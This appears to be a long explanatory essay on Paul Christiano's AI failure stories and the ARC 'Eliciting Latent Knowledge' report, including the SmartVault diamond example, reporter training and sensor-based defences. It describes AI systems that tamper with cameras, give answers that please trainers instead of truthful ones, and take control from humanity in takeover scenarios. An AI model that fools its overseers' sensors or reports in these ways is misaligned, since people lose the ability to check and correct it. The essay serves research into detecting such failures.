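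Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, thought society would probably fail in some other way first. For example, political factions might drive people collectively insane with AI-written propaganda. Christiano replied that the AI in the story is aligned well enough to protect people from such propaganda, for instance by screening their messages. He thought this problem, like computer security, was manageable in principle but possibly too hard for civilisation in practice. Dai also asked why researchers didn't use AI to improve alignment. Christiano said that they do, but that it wasn't clear this would change the main dynamic.

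### Other ways it could go

In the story, the models all learn to make the world look good to human judges with AI assistance, and much depends on that goal. A model whose goal involved only the data used in its own training would need to seize only the computers it runs on, not every camera. A model with some unrelated goal might behave well in training to gain power later, and it could leave the sensors alone as long as nobody could take back what it controls. Christiano thinks these versions usually fail earlier. They offer more technical ways out, but building more sensors does less to fix them. He expected some people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, to find his version extremely implausible for that reason. He chose it partly because he cares about outer alignment in particular, and partly because people who understood events well enough to survive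 this failure could probably also catch a treacherous system.

In the story, the world goes from slightly strange to beyond human control in about three years, which felt a bit fast to him. He guessed it would take between 3 and 30 years, and thought a slower change would be much less frightening because people would have time to solve the problems. When a reader asked why he expected a better outcome than the one he had written, he said he thought future people would get far more thinking done before the crisis than they do in the story, and so make much more progress. But he doubted that society would be as competent and united as it is in the story. AI systems might be committing fraud and theft everywhere much earlier, while the mechanisms for correcting them broke down.

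### What sensors add to the 2019 story

In the 2019 story, people pursue crude measures such as profit and reported crime. The people in the 2021 story know that figures can be false and spend heavily on checking them. Better measurement protects them for a long time, but they still lose because their measurements improve only as fast as they can think of new things to check, while the systems they inspect improve much faster and end up running the inspection.

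The 2021 story also describes in detail a stage that Christiano had only mentioned to Shulman in 2019, the long period in which defences against sensor tampering hold. In the story, they work for years before they break. This makes the failure easier to examine, but it also makes the failure depend on assumptions that Christiano considered unlikely.

The two stories also differ in what people need to know. In the 2019 story, many of the neglected goals, such as a better life or real control over resources, were hard even to define. By the end of the 2021 story, people can't answer ordinary questions that have definite answers, such as whether a factory makes weapons or whether a camera shows the street in front of it. The machines that falsify the pictures need to know many of those answers to keep up the deception, but nobody has a way to get the machines to report them.

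## How failure stories became a question about what a model knows

The ELK report proposes that people try to get the answers from the machines themselves instead of competing with them over sensors. Christiano had set out most of this idea in June 2020, ten months before he published his 2021 story of the failing sensors.

### Facts that nobody can check

*Inaccessible Information* (Christiano, 2020) begins with a model that is very good at predicting what a person, Alice, will say next. People can train it by comparing its predictions with what she says. To predict well, the model may need a detailed representation of what Alice is thinking, because her thoughts explain her words. But the model doesn't output that representation, and nobody could check it against her actual thoughts.

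Christiano calls information accessible if people can check it using other accessible information. He also counts information that a model provides by transfer, when the simplest model that gives checkable answers also gives other correct answers. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah gives the example of a system trained to predict the next day that can also predict the next month. All other information is inaccessible. Alice's thoughts are probably inaccessible, because putting them into words takes extra machinery that a model doesn't need to predict her speech.

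*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* illustrates the problem by imagining a world that has machine learning but no Newtonian mechanics. People there train a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it forecasts the planets' motion accurately. They still have no theory of gravity, even if the network's calculations amount to one. Christiano worried less about scientific theories, which are usually simple, than about something like intuition. For example, a programmer may sense that some code will be hard to maintain but be unable to justify the feeling much beyond saying that such feelings have been right before.

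The obvious remedy is to train the model to report what it knows about Alice. Christiano compares two policies that such training might produce. The honest policy puts the model's picture of Alice's mind into words. The instrumental policy gives whichever answer would make the trainer happiest. Suppose Alice tells everyone she likes her job, but the model best explains her short emails and frequent sick days by assuming she wants to leave. If the trainer asks whether she is happy, the honest policy answers no, while the instrumental policy answers yes because the trainer believes Alice. If Alice has confided in the trainer, both policies answer no. So when the trainer knows the truth, both policies earn the same reward.

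Training may even favour the instrumental policy. It only has to make the substitution, whereas the honest policy has to learn how to describe thoughts. The instrumental policy also scores higher whenever the truth looks slightly wrong to the trainer. A weak model would carry out this policy badly because it wouldn't understand how people score its answers, but Christiano expected this handicap to disappear by the time models reached human level.

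The post also explains why this is dangerous and not just a missed opportunity. Christiano imagines a company that makes every decision by A/B testing, trying two versions and keeping the one that does better on some easily checked metric. The company would use up everything it couldn't measure. Its code would become unmaintainable, its customers would lose patience, and it would get into trouble with regulators. This resembles the 2019 story at the scale of one firm. The 2020 post adds that an AI system may already hold the missing information, and that systems able to plan with it could outcompete people who can't get at it. People need access to one particular fact, how well things are really going for them, while a dangerous system needs only some accessible long-term goal that benefits from gaining influence, such as making paperclips.

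At the time, Christiano considered iterated amplification the best concrete strategy for alignment. In this method, people answer hard questions with the help of AI assistants that work on parts of each question, and then train a new model on the results. In debate, a related method, two AI systems argue before a human judge. Christiano thought both methods would eventually be limited by knowledge that the assistants or debaters never bring out. He considered this a plausible candidate for the "hard core" of the alignment problem.

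One reader questioned the idea of transfer, asking why a model's other answers should count as accessible when the simplest model that answers the checkable questions might be following the instrumental policy. Christiano replied that transfer counts only when the answers are right. A model that outputs 100 kilograms as Neptune's weight hasn't made Neptune's weight accessible. The reader responded that a correct answer is still of little use to someone who can't tell it from a false one. This seems right, and it is why a solution has to include grounds for trusting the model's answers. Another reader suspected that any method of unlocking the information would either reduce performance or create a new weakness. Christiano saw no obvious way forward but thought there were enough plausible approaches to make the problem exciting.

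The reply with the planets treats the post as a general argument for understanding how models work instead of judging them only by their inputs and outputs. Christiano later pursued a version of this aim. In *returning to arc*, he describes his main focus as finding mechanistic explanations of how neural networks behave and using them to detect misalignment.

The December 2021 report replaces Alice's words with camera images and her thoughts with the location of a diamond. It relies on the same argument that a model has to represent hidden causes to predict their visible effects. The report's human simulator, a reporter that outputs what a person would believe after seeing the video, closely resembles the instrumental policy.

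### Stories as tests of an algorithm

In *My research methodology*, from March 2021, Christiano describes his search for a training method that avoids what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists correction. The method should work whatever neural networks turn out to learn, so he alternates between thinking of a method and thinking of a plausible story in which it fails. He rules out a method if he can think of one such story, or a story in which the method can't compete with the unaligned benchmark.

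These stories are a few lines long and are about an algorithm rather than a society. They also don't have to be likely. When Shah asked how compelling a story had to be, Christiano said he treated a story as plausible until someone showed that it wasn't. By this standard, the pessimistic assumptions of his 2021 story make it a poor forecast but don't much weaken it as a counterexample, which only has to be possible.

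The post gives three examples, and the second and third each start from a proposal meant to fix the previous failure. Christiano begins with the benchmark itself, a planner that picks actions by how highly people would rate the predicted video. In the failure story, the AI changes some configuration files, creating a security hole people don't understand. It also sends an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. The cameras then show a fiction that looks better than any future the AI could really bring about. Christiano thought something like this was pretty likely to happen eventually, but far from certain.

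People might respond by training AI assistants to point out consequences they have missed. Here Christiano retells the argument of *Inaccessible Information*, with cameras in place of Alice. The AI has learned a model of the physical world that also predicts "off-screen" events, such as what code is running on a computer. The search that found this model was too large for assistants to repeat piece by piece. People who use the model can't tell whether computers outside the camera's view are about to hack the cameras, but they fall behind economically if they refuse to use it.

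The next proposal, imitative generalization, searches only among models that people can understand, perhaps with help from assistants, for one that seems plausible to them and lets them predict the video. Christiano's counterexample is an AI that describes the world in terms of atoms and can read the camera data straight off its simulation. To predict as well as the AI, people need all the facts about atoms. Facts about how atoms make up the things people care about would complicate the model without improving its predictions. The search therefore leaves those facts out, and people can predict every pixel without knowing whether someone has hacked the camera.

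This last story turned out to be inconsistent, because a computer can't run a detailed physical simulation of a world that contains the computer itself. But the AI could still reason in terms more fine-grained than human ones, or simply alien, which would cause the same difficulty. Christiano therefore kept the revised story and went back to improving the proposal.

Many people doubted that they could learn anything about real networks from stories about such tidy models, since real networks don't learn to simulate atoms. Christiano agreed that real models would be messier. But he expected their computation to include steps similar to logical deduction or simple physics, and he knew of no alignment method that works because a model is complicated. He therefore presumed that a method that fails in the simple case would probably fail in the messy one too, which is reasonable, though he had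 no proof. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that its approach may completely miss strategies that exploit structure in realistic models, but the approach lets it consider many ideas quickly without implementing them.

Christiano guessed there was a 25 to 50% chance of finding a method for which nobody could think of a plausible failure story. If every method failed, he hoped to combine the failure stories into an explanation of why alignment might be impossible, which he would also have considered a kind of victory. He mentioned modern cryptography as a precedent, where researchers began with stories about how someone might learn a secret and gradually arrived at exact definitions of security.

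The ELK report uses much of this. Christiano and colleagues present their approach as a game between a builder and a breaker, and say in a footnote that *My research methodology* describes "essentially the same methodology". They also ask how to train a model to report its knowledge of "off-screen events". Their counterexample to imitative generalization resembles the story about atoms. The best model of the world may not include familiar concepts such as "diamond" or "robber", so people who adopt it can no longer answer questions about diamonds or robbers.

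### Honest answers and predicted answers

In mid-2021 Christiano returned to the instrumental policy in a post called *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. A model trained on human answers may learn to predict those answers without drawing on its own latent knowledge. Christiano wanted to find a way to make training favor the honest policy, and he explored his proposal further in a follow-up.

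Christiano and colleagues describe a case in which the model already understands people. To predict video of a greenhouse with the owner in it, a model has to predict what the owner will do, so it needs some picture of how the owner thinks. When someone asks whether the tomatoes are ripe, the model can use that picture to work out what the owner would say. This may be easier than learning to translate its knowledge of the plants into words.

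The proposed remedy relied on consistency between the model's answers and its predictions. The December report contains an algorithm with a very similar structure, which can be illustrated with a simplified calculation. Suppose it takes 1,000 units of information to describe the predictor, 50 to describe a human simulator, and 80 to describe a direct translator, the reporter that puts the predictor's knowledge into human terms. If training selects the simplest combination, it selects the human simulator, at 1,050 units against 1,080. But the translator works like a dictionary between the human picture of the world and the predictor's, so someone who has it and knows the human picture already knows a good deal about the predictor. If this saves 60 units in describing the predictor, the total with the translator falls to 1,020, and training selects the translator, which answers honestly.

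But the saving can't be larger than the predictor's own description. A predictor that applies one simple physical law to a vast number of atoms might take only 20 units to describe. Even if the translator saved all 20, the total would be 80 units, compared with 70 for the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues reject the algorithm in the worst case for essentially this reason.

The authors also changed the problem. Some earlier ideas would stop the reporter from borrowing the predictor's understanding of people. But a reporter could learn to imitate people on its own, and this might still be simpler than translating from a very complicated predictor. The authors focused on this case because they considered it harder. It also requires fewer assumptions, since it applies even when the predictor knows nothing about human behaviour.

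### Older work on translating between models

Other researchers had been working on a similar problem for about a decade. An ontology here is the set of things and properties that a person or machine uses to describe the world. Suppose someone builds a machine to protect a diamond and defines "diamond" as a kind of solid object. The machine later learns a better theory of physics that contains only atoms. Its goal now refers to something that isn't in its description of the world. Researchers call this an ontological crisis, and they call the task of matching the machine's concepts with human ones ontology identification.

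*Ontological crises in artificial agents' value systems* is the earliest account Christiano and colleagues know of. It proposes to match the states of two models so that matched states behave alike. They think this fails when someone tampers with a sensor. If the diamond is gone but the camera shows it in place, people will observe exactly what they would expect if it were safe, so the best match for the theft is "the diamond is safe". They add that this probably wouldn't surprise its authors, who didn't claim to have a solution for the worst case.

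Researchers who study "generalizable environment goals" want to define rewards that depend on the state of the world rather than on what a system observes. A greenhouse system with such a goal would gain nothing by holding a photograph in front of the lens. But it is hard to specify the goal when people can only give the system observations. ELK is one possible solution, since a model that honestly reports the state of the plants could supply the reward.

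In "Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger", Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) discusses what Christiano and colleagues regard as essentially the same counterexample as their human simulator. People try to point at something in the world by labelling examples, but their labels depend on what they believe, so the best way to predict the labels is to model the people, including their mistakes. Yudkowsky seems to have been mainly concerned with such mistakes and with the human model inside the predictor. Christiano and colleagues ask which reporter training would produce even if every label were correct. They suspected that researchers could find ways to reduce or tolerate errors, but that training's tendency to produce the wrong reporter might be a more basic obstacle.

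John Wentworth's "pointers problem" is the problem of determining which variables in the environment, or in another model of the world, correspond to the hidden variables in an agent's own model. For example, if a person wants a friend to be happy, what, if anything, in an AI's model corresponds to "friend" and "happy"? Christiano and colleagues consider this essentially equivalent to ontology identification. They also quote Wentworth's view that outer alignment "is mostly the pointer problem".

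The ELK report is narrower than most of this work. Christiano and colleagues want answers only in cases as straightforward as sensor tampering, whereas earlier writers often wanted a translation that would work even in very unfamiliar situations. They also focus on models trained by gradient descent, and are less inclined to assume that these models contain anything people would recognise as a picture of the world. They considered calling the report "narrow ontology identification", but chose another name after talking to other researchers, including some at MIRI.

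The method also has a partial precedent in Yudkowsky's 2015 text on the "methodology of foreseeable difficulties". Christiano and colleagues say they are more open than Yudkowsky to strange but possible counterexamples and don't claim that aligning powerful AI requires their method. They give MIRI researchers "significant epistemic credit" for being interested in ontology identification long before they were. Their acknowledgment indicates that MIRI worked on the problem first, but it doesn't explain how Christiano came to it. In *My research methodology*, he describes much of his progress over the previous ten years as rediscovering things other people already knew.

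### How much the stories contributed

Christiano and colleagues don't name the 2019 or 2021 story in the main text, appendices or footnotes of the ELK report. They don't name *Inaccessible Information* either, though one footnote points readers to other posts on Christiano's blog, where the 2020 post first appeared. But they do cite *My research methodology*, which retells the 2020 argument as one of its examples, so there is a documented, if indirect, connection between *Inaccessible Information* and the report. The evidence connecting the two stories to the report is their resemblance to it and their timing.

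The stories and the problem resemble each other mainly in sharing the unaligned benchmark. The SmartVault, the report's diamond vault, has the same parts as the system in *My research methodology*, and the 2021 story ends with the same kind of failure on the scale of a civilisation. But the benchmark is older than both stories. When Shulman raised it in the comments on the 2019 post, he was reminding Christiano of something Christiano had already written. Christiano also told a reader that *Inaccessible Information* dealt with the same kinds of hard cases as a text from a year and a half earlier, which would date those cases to around the end of 2018. The shared benchmark therefore suggests that the stories and the problem have a common source, but it doesn't show that one led to the other.

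A passage near the end of the ELK report resembles the 2021 story more closely. It describes a scenario in which people understand so little that they can't tell what a complicated factory in Tanzania is making. The factory might be building tiny drones that will try to kill everyone and rewrite the world's data centres to record the maximum reward. The 2021 story also has factories that nobody can understand, dangerous drones, and machines that seize the data centres and falsify the training data. Christiano published that story only eight months earlier, so it probably influenced the passage. But the passage is part of an argument for taking ELK seriously, as an example of a situation that nobody the authors spoke to was willing to accept, and doesn't explain where the problem came from.

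The only such account in the report traces Christiano's interest in ontology identification to a different source, a "more ominous failure case" in which gradient descent produces a competent consequentialist, a capable system that chooses its actions for their results. He looked for a way to learn what such a system knows without building it, so that people could use the knowledge. But suppose the system cares about something simple in its own terms, such as what the cameras record. Even people who had its whole model of the world couldn't use it productively or tell whether its plans were dangerous. They would first have to find out which parts of the model correspond to things they understand.

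This starting point is closer to Part II of the 2019 post, where training produces systems that seek influence, than to the story about bad metrics. It also differs from the 2021 story, in which inner alignment is a fairly small problem. The account covers only ontology identification, and the authors didn't know whether ontology identification was 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK. They also don't say how Christiano came to the larger problem.

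The stories and the problem most likely developed side by side, from the benchmark and from Christiano's doubts about amplification. This is an inference, but it fits the dates better than a direct progression from the stories in 2019 to the problem in December 2021. Christiano hadn't abandoned the stories by then. In his interview with Filan, published in the same month as the report, his default picture of failure was still a world that gradually drifts "off the rails". He and his colleagues also write in the report that behind every counterexample to ELK is a scenario in which a powerful AI deliberately and permanently takes control from humanity.

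## The SmartVault and what it keeps from the stories

The ELK report's central scenario is much smaller in scale than a takeover. Someone builds an AI system to protect a diamond from theft. The diamond stands on a pedestal in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators (moving parts that a computer controls). Operating the actuators in the right combination could stop even a very sophisticated robbery. The owner can see the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate all the actuators, so the AI system has to do it.

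### How the vault chooses a plan

The system plans like the one in the greenhouse. The predictor takes the camera's footage and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts the video that would follow. A reward model then rates how safe the diamond would look to people, and a search picks the sequence with the highest rating. For simplicity, Christiano and colleagues have the system choose the whole sequence in advance. A real system might act, observe and plan again, which complicates the planning but in their view doesn't affect the problem.

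People can follow some of the sequences, such as closing a door when a thief approaches, but they can judge the more complicated ones only by the forecast video. Such a sequence might protect the diamond, but it might also swap the diamond for a fake or feed the camera a false picture, and people would rate all of these the same if the videos looked the same.

Suppose a thief is on the way and the search has found three promising plans. The shutter plan lowers a steel shutter, which the owner understands. The trap plan moves hundreds of parts in an order nobody can follow and catches the thief. The picture plan is just as baffling, but its movements slide a picture of the diamond in front of the lens while the thief leaves with the real one. These numbers are invented:

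| Plan | Chance the camera shows the diamond | Chance the diamond is there | Score if the owner also gets a truthful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutter | 80% | 80% | 80 |
| Trap | 97% | 97% | 97 |
| Picture | 99% | 5% | At most 5 |

If people rate only the video, a plan's score is the chance that the camera shows the diamond. The search picks the picture plan, which scores 99 points to the trap plan's 97, and the owner almost certainly loses the diamond. The owner could refuse every plan they don't understand, but that leaves only the shutter plan, which has a one-in-five chance of theft.

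Now suppose the owner can ask about each predicted outcome "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and get a truthful answer. The owner approves an outcome only if the video shows the diamond and the answer is yes. The shutter and trap plans keep their scores, because under both plans the camera shows the diamond exactly when it is there. The picture plan's score falls to 5 at most, so the search picks the trap plan. The owner still doesn't know how the trap works or how the picture plan would have fooled the camera. But as Christiano and colleagues point out, a "no" is enough to reject a plan, even if nobody understands the tampering.

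The answers have to be very reliable, though, because the search picks the plan with the highest score. If it finds 1,000 variants of the picture plan and the answer is truthful for 999 of them, the remaining one still scores 99 and the search picks it. An error rate of one in a thousand would be excellent for most purposes, but it is too high here. It is also unclear how to train a reporter to answer truthfully at all, since it may learn to repeat what people would believe.

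### Whether the predictor knows about the theft

Asking the question helps only if the predictor has the answer, and Christiano and colleagues argue that it intuitively does. Once the picture is in front of the lens, what the camera shows no longer depends on the state of the room, so a predictor that still forecasts the video correctly must somehow have taken the picture into account.

The argument is stronger for tampering than for theft. In *Some Hacky ELK Ideas*, John Wentworth imagines a thief who has the real diamond and uses it to produce a perfect false feed. The sensors then give the same readings whether or not the thief takes the diamond away, so the predictor may never work out which happened. It would still need to know that the feed is false, which is enough to make the owner suspicious. Wentworth thinks it might also be possible to calculate from the predictor's picture of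 the world whether the theft took place. But that would go beyond ELK, which aims only to elicit what the model has already worked out.

### What the vault keeps

The vault has much in common with the two stories, although most of the close matches are with *Another (outer) alignment failure story*.

| Common element | In the stories | In the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Plans no one understands | Chief executives sound informed only because AI assistants supply their talking points | The owner can't follow most sequences of actions |
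| Judgement by results | Investors look at their balances, and police forces at reported crime | People rate the forecast video |
| Added sensors | People install more cameras and audit the auditors | The owner could install many cameras that watch each other |
| Tampering without malice | Drones give up a city and fake its messages, because the war game scores how things look | The search picks a false video because it has the highest rating |
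| Pressure to use the system anyway | A country that stops alone becomes militarily irrelevant | Such planning may work so well that somebody uses it despite the risk |

The SmartVault matches the stories most closely in how people judge plans. In both cases, people can't tell whether a plan makes sense, so they judge it by whether its outcome looks good. In the 2021 story, this kind of training produces systems that try to make things look good to people. But in the SmartVault, the diamond can disappear without any part of the system trying to deceive the owner, because the predictor only forecasts and the search only ranks.

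The SmartVault's owner has no rivals and could hire guards instead, so the example itself contains little pressure to use the system. That pressure is more a reason to take the example seriously, since other people might still build planners that nobody understands.

### What the simplifications buy

The most useful simplification is that people rarely disagree about whether a diamond is in a room, so everyone can agree when a method for training the reporter has failed. People can argue at length about many of the neglected goals in the 2019 story, as they can about whether a society is better off.

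"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses this to define a counterexample. To defeat a proposed method, a critic has to describe a case in which the model understands the question, its answer is unambiguously wrong, and it knows that the answer is wrong. For example, suppose the predictor forecasts that the camera will show a diamond because a thief will leave a convincing fake. If it can also predict how people use the words "diamond" and "still in the room", it has what it needs to answer "no", so a "yes" would be a clear failure. The paper sets aside cases where the right answer is debatable, such as whether a diamond is still the same one after somebody has replaced its atoms one by one over many years.

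The question is also about the room, not the AI. The owner can reject the picture plan without deciding whether the system is lying, what it is trying to do, or whether a machine can intend anything. Those questions would come up immediately in a story about scheming machines, and they may matter for other dangers.

Separating the predictor from the search also helps, because it gives researchers a definite place to look for the missing information. A real system may not have these separate parts. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* notes that the same problem arises if a neural network learns to choose actions internally using a similar predictor. Even so, the post calls sensor tampering "one of the conceptually cleanest alignment problems".

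The diamond can stand in for more important things. Suppose the cameras show healthy, happy people. Christiano and colleagues list ways this could be false:

- The recorded data may not come from the cameras.
- A camera may be pointing at a moving picture.
- The people may be machines built to look human, or actors trained to look happy.
- The people may be the original ones, but with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons.

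In each case the footage looks normal only because somebody worked to make it look that way, and the same is true of the fake diamond. People usually assume that the camera shows a diamond because there is one. The goal in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is to get an answer that tells them when this explanation is wrong. The answer doesn't need to include a full account of the trick.

A problem this small is also easier for outsiders to work on. When the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for solutions in early 2022, it received 197 proposals within two months. Its *ELK prize results* announced 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total. The quality surprised the organisers, but most proposals explored approaches the Center had already considered.

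Researchers can write the vault as a short computer program. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), the vault is a list of objects, and the diamond is safe if the list still contains a diamond after a protector's code and a robber's code have run. The measurements check how shiny and hard the contents are and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". A rock as hard as a diamond can pass the hardness check, but the program can always check whether the list contains a diamond.

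### More cameras

Installing more or better sensors can protect the diamond, but only until the search finds a good enough way to fool them. For example, a second camera might see behind the picture and reduce the picture plan's chance of success from 99% to 60%. The search would then choose the trap plan, and the diamond would be safe without anyone questioning the predictor. But if the search later finds a way to replace the diamond with a replica that fools both cameras 98% of the time, that plan beats the trap plan by one percentage point.

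Christiano and colleagues favour having many independent sensors, but they give two reasons for not relying on them. First, the defence may fail against a sophisticated system with complex plans. Its success would depend on the particular sensors and system, while they want a training method that works even in the worst case. Second, an owner who has to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI is in an unnecessarily dangerous and unstable position. Christiano and colleagues would prefer a world in which powerful systems aren't looking for plans to fool people or withholding critical information.

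The second reason seems more persuasive to anyone who doesn't share the worst-case standard. Most security is an empirical matter, and banks install cameras even though a thief might someday defeat them, but they don't hire a guard who will rob them as soon as the cameras fail.

### Sensors the system doesn't know about

Some researchers proposed showing the people who label the training examples readings from extra cameras, microphones or seismographs, while the predictor would forecast only what the original camera will show. The labelers might then notice tampering that the original camera misses, and so provide more accurate answers for training the reporter.

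The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* replies that training might produce a better human simulator, a reporter that predicts every sensor, including the extra ones, and gives the answer a person would reach after seeing them all. That may take little more computation than predicting one sensor. The model could detect the new devices or infer their positions from the developers' past behavior. If it was uncertain, it could guess what the extra sensor would show and predict what a person would conclude from that.

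The developers could try to keep all mention of the new sensors out of the training data. This would make the sensors harder to guess, but a model that has learned a lot about people may still predict that they would install hidden microphones.

Wentworth's version doesn't train a reporter. The predictor forecasts all the sensors, but the search considers only the main ones. If *M* stands for the later readings of the main sensors and *u* for how highly the owner rates them, the search picks the actions *A* that maximise

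E[*u*(*M*) | do(*A*), earlier readings],

which is the expected rating if the system takes those actions. The held-out readings don't appear in this formula. A plan that fools only the main camera therefore scores the same as one that fools every sensor, and it scores higher if fooling the others uses up anything the plan needs. The owner can compare the two sets of forecasts, and a mismatch suggests tampering.

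The method cleverly relies on the search not being optimized to fool the held-out sensor, but the search might still fool it by accident. For example, a picture placed far from two neighbouring cameras blocks the view of both. Commenters pointed out that accidental fooling becomes more likely as the number of main cameras grows, because one good replica is then easier to make than a separate trick for each camera. The method works best if the held-out sensors measure something quite different, such as weight or sound.

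The comparison also loses value when people use its results to improve the system. Suppose that out of 100 designs, 60 fool only the main camera, 10 fool every sensor and 30 protect the diamond. The last two groups pass the check, so 75% of the designs that pass protect the diamond. The developers then modify the 60 that failed until they pass too. If 50 of those now fool every sensor and 10 protect the diamond, all 100 designs pass but only 40 protect the diamond. One commenter concluded that the proposal was less a way to solve ELK than a way to detect a failure to solve it, and that it might work only once. Wentworth agreed. Another commenter thought it would remain useful for several rounds, especially if the developers switched to a completely different approach after each failure.

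An outside thief is harder to handle, because the thief may want to fool the held-out sensors too. If the thief doesn't know about a tiny flaw in the diamond, the false picture won't include it, and a comparison with earlier footage may expose the trick, but a thief who has the real diamond can copy the flaw. A thief with access to the reporter can also ask whether it expects a theft and then do the opposite, so no reporter could always be right. Wentworth therefore assumes the thief can't use the system, though he wouldn't make this assumption for alignment as a whole.

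### Sensors that don't exist

Another proposal is to train a model to predict what any sensor would show, given a description of the sensor. The developers install sensors in random places and train the model on their descriptions and readings. Then they use it to predict the readings of sensors they never installed. If the original camera shows the diamond but the model predicts that a camera behind the pedestal would show an empty stand, people have a reason to investigate.

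The Alignment Research Center objects that every sensor in the training data existed. A model that understands the world well may infer that the camera behind the pedestal doesn't exist. It might then predict what would appear in the dataset if somebody entered a description of a nonexistent camera, which could be anything. If the result was static, people would at least notice the problem. The developers could construct examples of what imaginary sensors ought to show, but then the model might learn to predict how the developers construct examples. This brings back the original difficulty of getting a model to describe the world rather than what people think about it.

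Even correct predictions might not help. Suppose the system finds every sensor in the building and tampers with it. An additional camera would have shown a false picture too, so a model that predicts the false picture has answered correctly. In a more extreme case, tiny machines take apart the objects in the room and replace them with copies, and no sensor would reveal the difference. If somebody breaks an egg to test whether it is real, the machines produce the sound of a cracking shell and make a yolk in time.

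People might instead ask another AI system to design an experiment after the event, such as building an X-ray machine to show the room is empty. But whatever interferes with the cameras may also interfere with the machines that carry out and record the experiment. The second system could also create false evidence of tampering in a room where nothing had happened. To guard against this, people might trust only short experiments, on the theory that exposing a trick takes fewer steps than inventing one.

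The Alignment Research Center gives a formula for a case where this rule fails. If a system spends 10*N* + 100 steps on tampering, exposing the tampering takes *N* steps. Simple tampering that takes 200 steps can be exposed in 10, as the rule assumes. But tampering that takes 3,100 steps needs 300 to expose, which is longer than it takes to fake evidence of tampering in an untouched room. The room with the most tampering would therefore look safer than a normal one.

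These replies establish at most that the failures are possible, because the post doesn't estimate how likely they are. Tiny machines that can imitate an egg would keep a hidden microphone from working in every case, but they are a poor reason for a vault's owner to do without one.

### Sensors too strong to fool

The Alignment Research Center later considered sensor hardening, which means making tampering more difficult than protecting the diamond, as a fallback. It might be needed if there is no efficient way to tell from a predictor's computation whether a good-looking result is real. A test for prime numbers illustrates this possibility. If *n* is prime and *a* is a smaller whole number, dividing *a*^*n* by *n* always leaves a remainder of *a*. Most numbers that aren't prime fail this test, but 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, passes for every *a*. Somebody who knew only this test and searched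 for primes with some rare property might keep finding numbers like 561 instead. Similarly, a predictor might forecast a picture of a diamond without containing anything that distinguishes real pictures from fake ones.

Better tests for primes exist, and Christiano knew of no case where two clearly different mechanisms gave the same result and no known efficient method could tell them apart. He still guessed there was only about a 20% chance of a general rule strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

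The case for hardening the sensors is reasonable. It is hard to imagine a human rebellion today succeeding without leaving any trace. AI systems could help design the sensors and look for weaknesses. People would only have to decide whether a particular record might be the result of tampering, and they could reject anything doubtful, so they wouldn't need a sensor that reliably signals a robot rebellion. Many frightening plans also involve building another AI system to do the tampering, and supervisors could watch for that.

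But a sensor reading may in practice be whatever is stored in a dataset in some data centre. A successful rebellion could erase the evidence there, however good the cameras were. Christiano was also frightened by the idea of a world where the most capable AI systems "want" to tamper with sensors and only the defenders' greater physical power stops them. A mistaken assumption or an outside shock could upset that balance. If people keep improving their sensors, the systems might work well for a long time and then suddenly disempower humanity, much as in the 2021 story.

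One reader suggested putting a security tag inside the diamond that continuously proves its identity to the camera using a secret code. To fake the picture, a thief would have to extract the code or take over the tag's signals between two frames of video. Christiano thought it quite plausible that such techniques could protect sensors even against attackers far more capable than people. But the tag would need its own sensors to detect an attack in time to destroy the code. He also wanted a solution to alignment that didn't depend entirely on such techniques.

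## Why a model trained to answer questions may repeat what humans would believe

If every forecast came with a truthful answer about the diamond, the vault's owner could reject any plan that fools the camera. But nobody can program the model to give such answers, because nobody knows how the predictor stores information about the diamond. The owner has to train part of the model to produce these answers, and can only reward answers that people can judge.

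### Training the reporter

In Christiano and colleagues' setup, the predictor first works out what is going on, then turns the result into a video. The reporter is a second output branch that starts after the first step, so it can read everything the predictor has worked out. It takes a question such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and answers in words.

The simplest way to train the reporter, which *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* calls the baseline, starts with letting a weak AI run the vault for a while. People can follow everything a weak AI does, including its occasional clumsy attempts to tamper with the camera. They watch the videos and answer questions about them, and the developers train the reporter to give the same answers. The developers then use the reporter on the strong system's plans, which people can't follow, and hope that it stays honest. The paper presents this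 as plausible at first sight, since the predictor already has to understand the situation and translating that understanding into words may be the most natural way to answer.

To look for a way this could fail, they need to specify what the predictor computes, so they model it as a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram in which arrows show how variables depend on each other, with probabilities attached to each arrow. In a net for a greenhouse, the vent affects the temperature, the temperature affects the plants, and the plants affect the camera image. If the camera shows wilted plants, the net gives a higher probability that the vent was shut. Working out such probabilities from what is known is called inference.

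The predictor's net for the vault has variables for the actions, the video so far, the video to come, and other details, from the voltage on a wire to the position of a thief. The predictor takes the actions and the video so far as given, infers probabilities for the other variables, and outputs the video to come. Those probabilities reflect any tampering the predictor has taken into account. The people who answer the training questions have their own net, with variables such as where the diamond is.

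Real networks are messier than this, but Christiano and colleagues would find it strange if a training method worked on messy predictors and failed on this simple one. They also tried several other simple kinds of predictor and found similar counterexamples for each.

### Two reporters with the same score

The owner wants the reporter to be a direct translator, which computes each variable in the human net from the variables in the predictor's net. Suppose the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, while people think of the diamond as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" or "out of the country". The translator finds the points where the diamond is and answers with the description that fits.

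The human simulator takes only the actions and the video from the predictor, then works out what a person would conclude from them. The predictor may have calculated exactly where the diamond is, but the human simulator doesn't use that result.

An example with invented numbers shows why training may not distinguish a model that reports what it knows from one that repeats what humans would believe. The developers have 1,000 easy videos that people label correctly. Later, the strong system produces 100 hard videos. All of them seem to show a safe diamond, but a thief has taken it in 30 of them.

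| Test | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Easy videos, all labels correct | 1,000 of 1,000 match | 1,000 of 1,000 match |
| Hard videos | 100 of 100 correct | 70 of 100 correct |
| Hidden thefts reported | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
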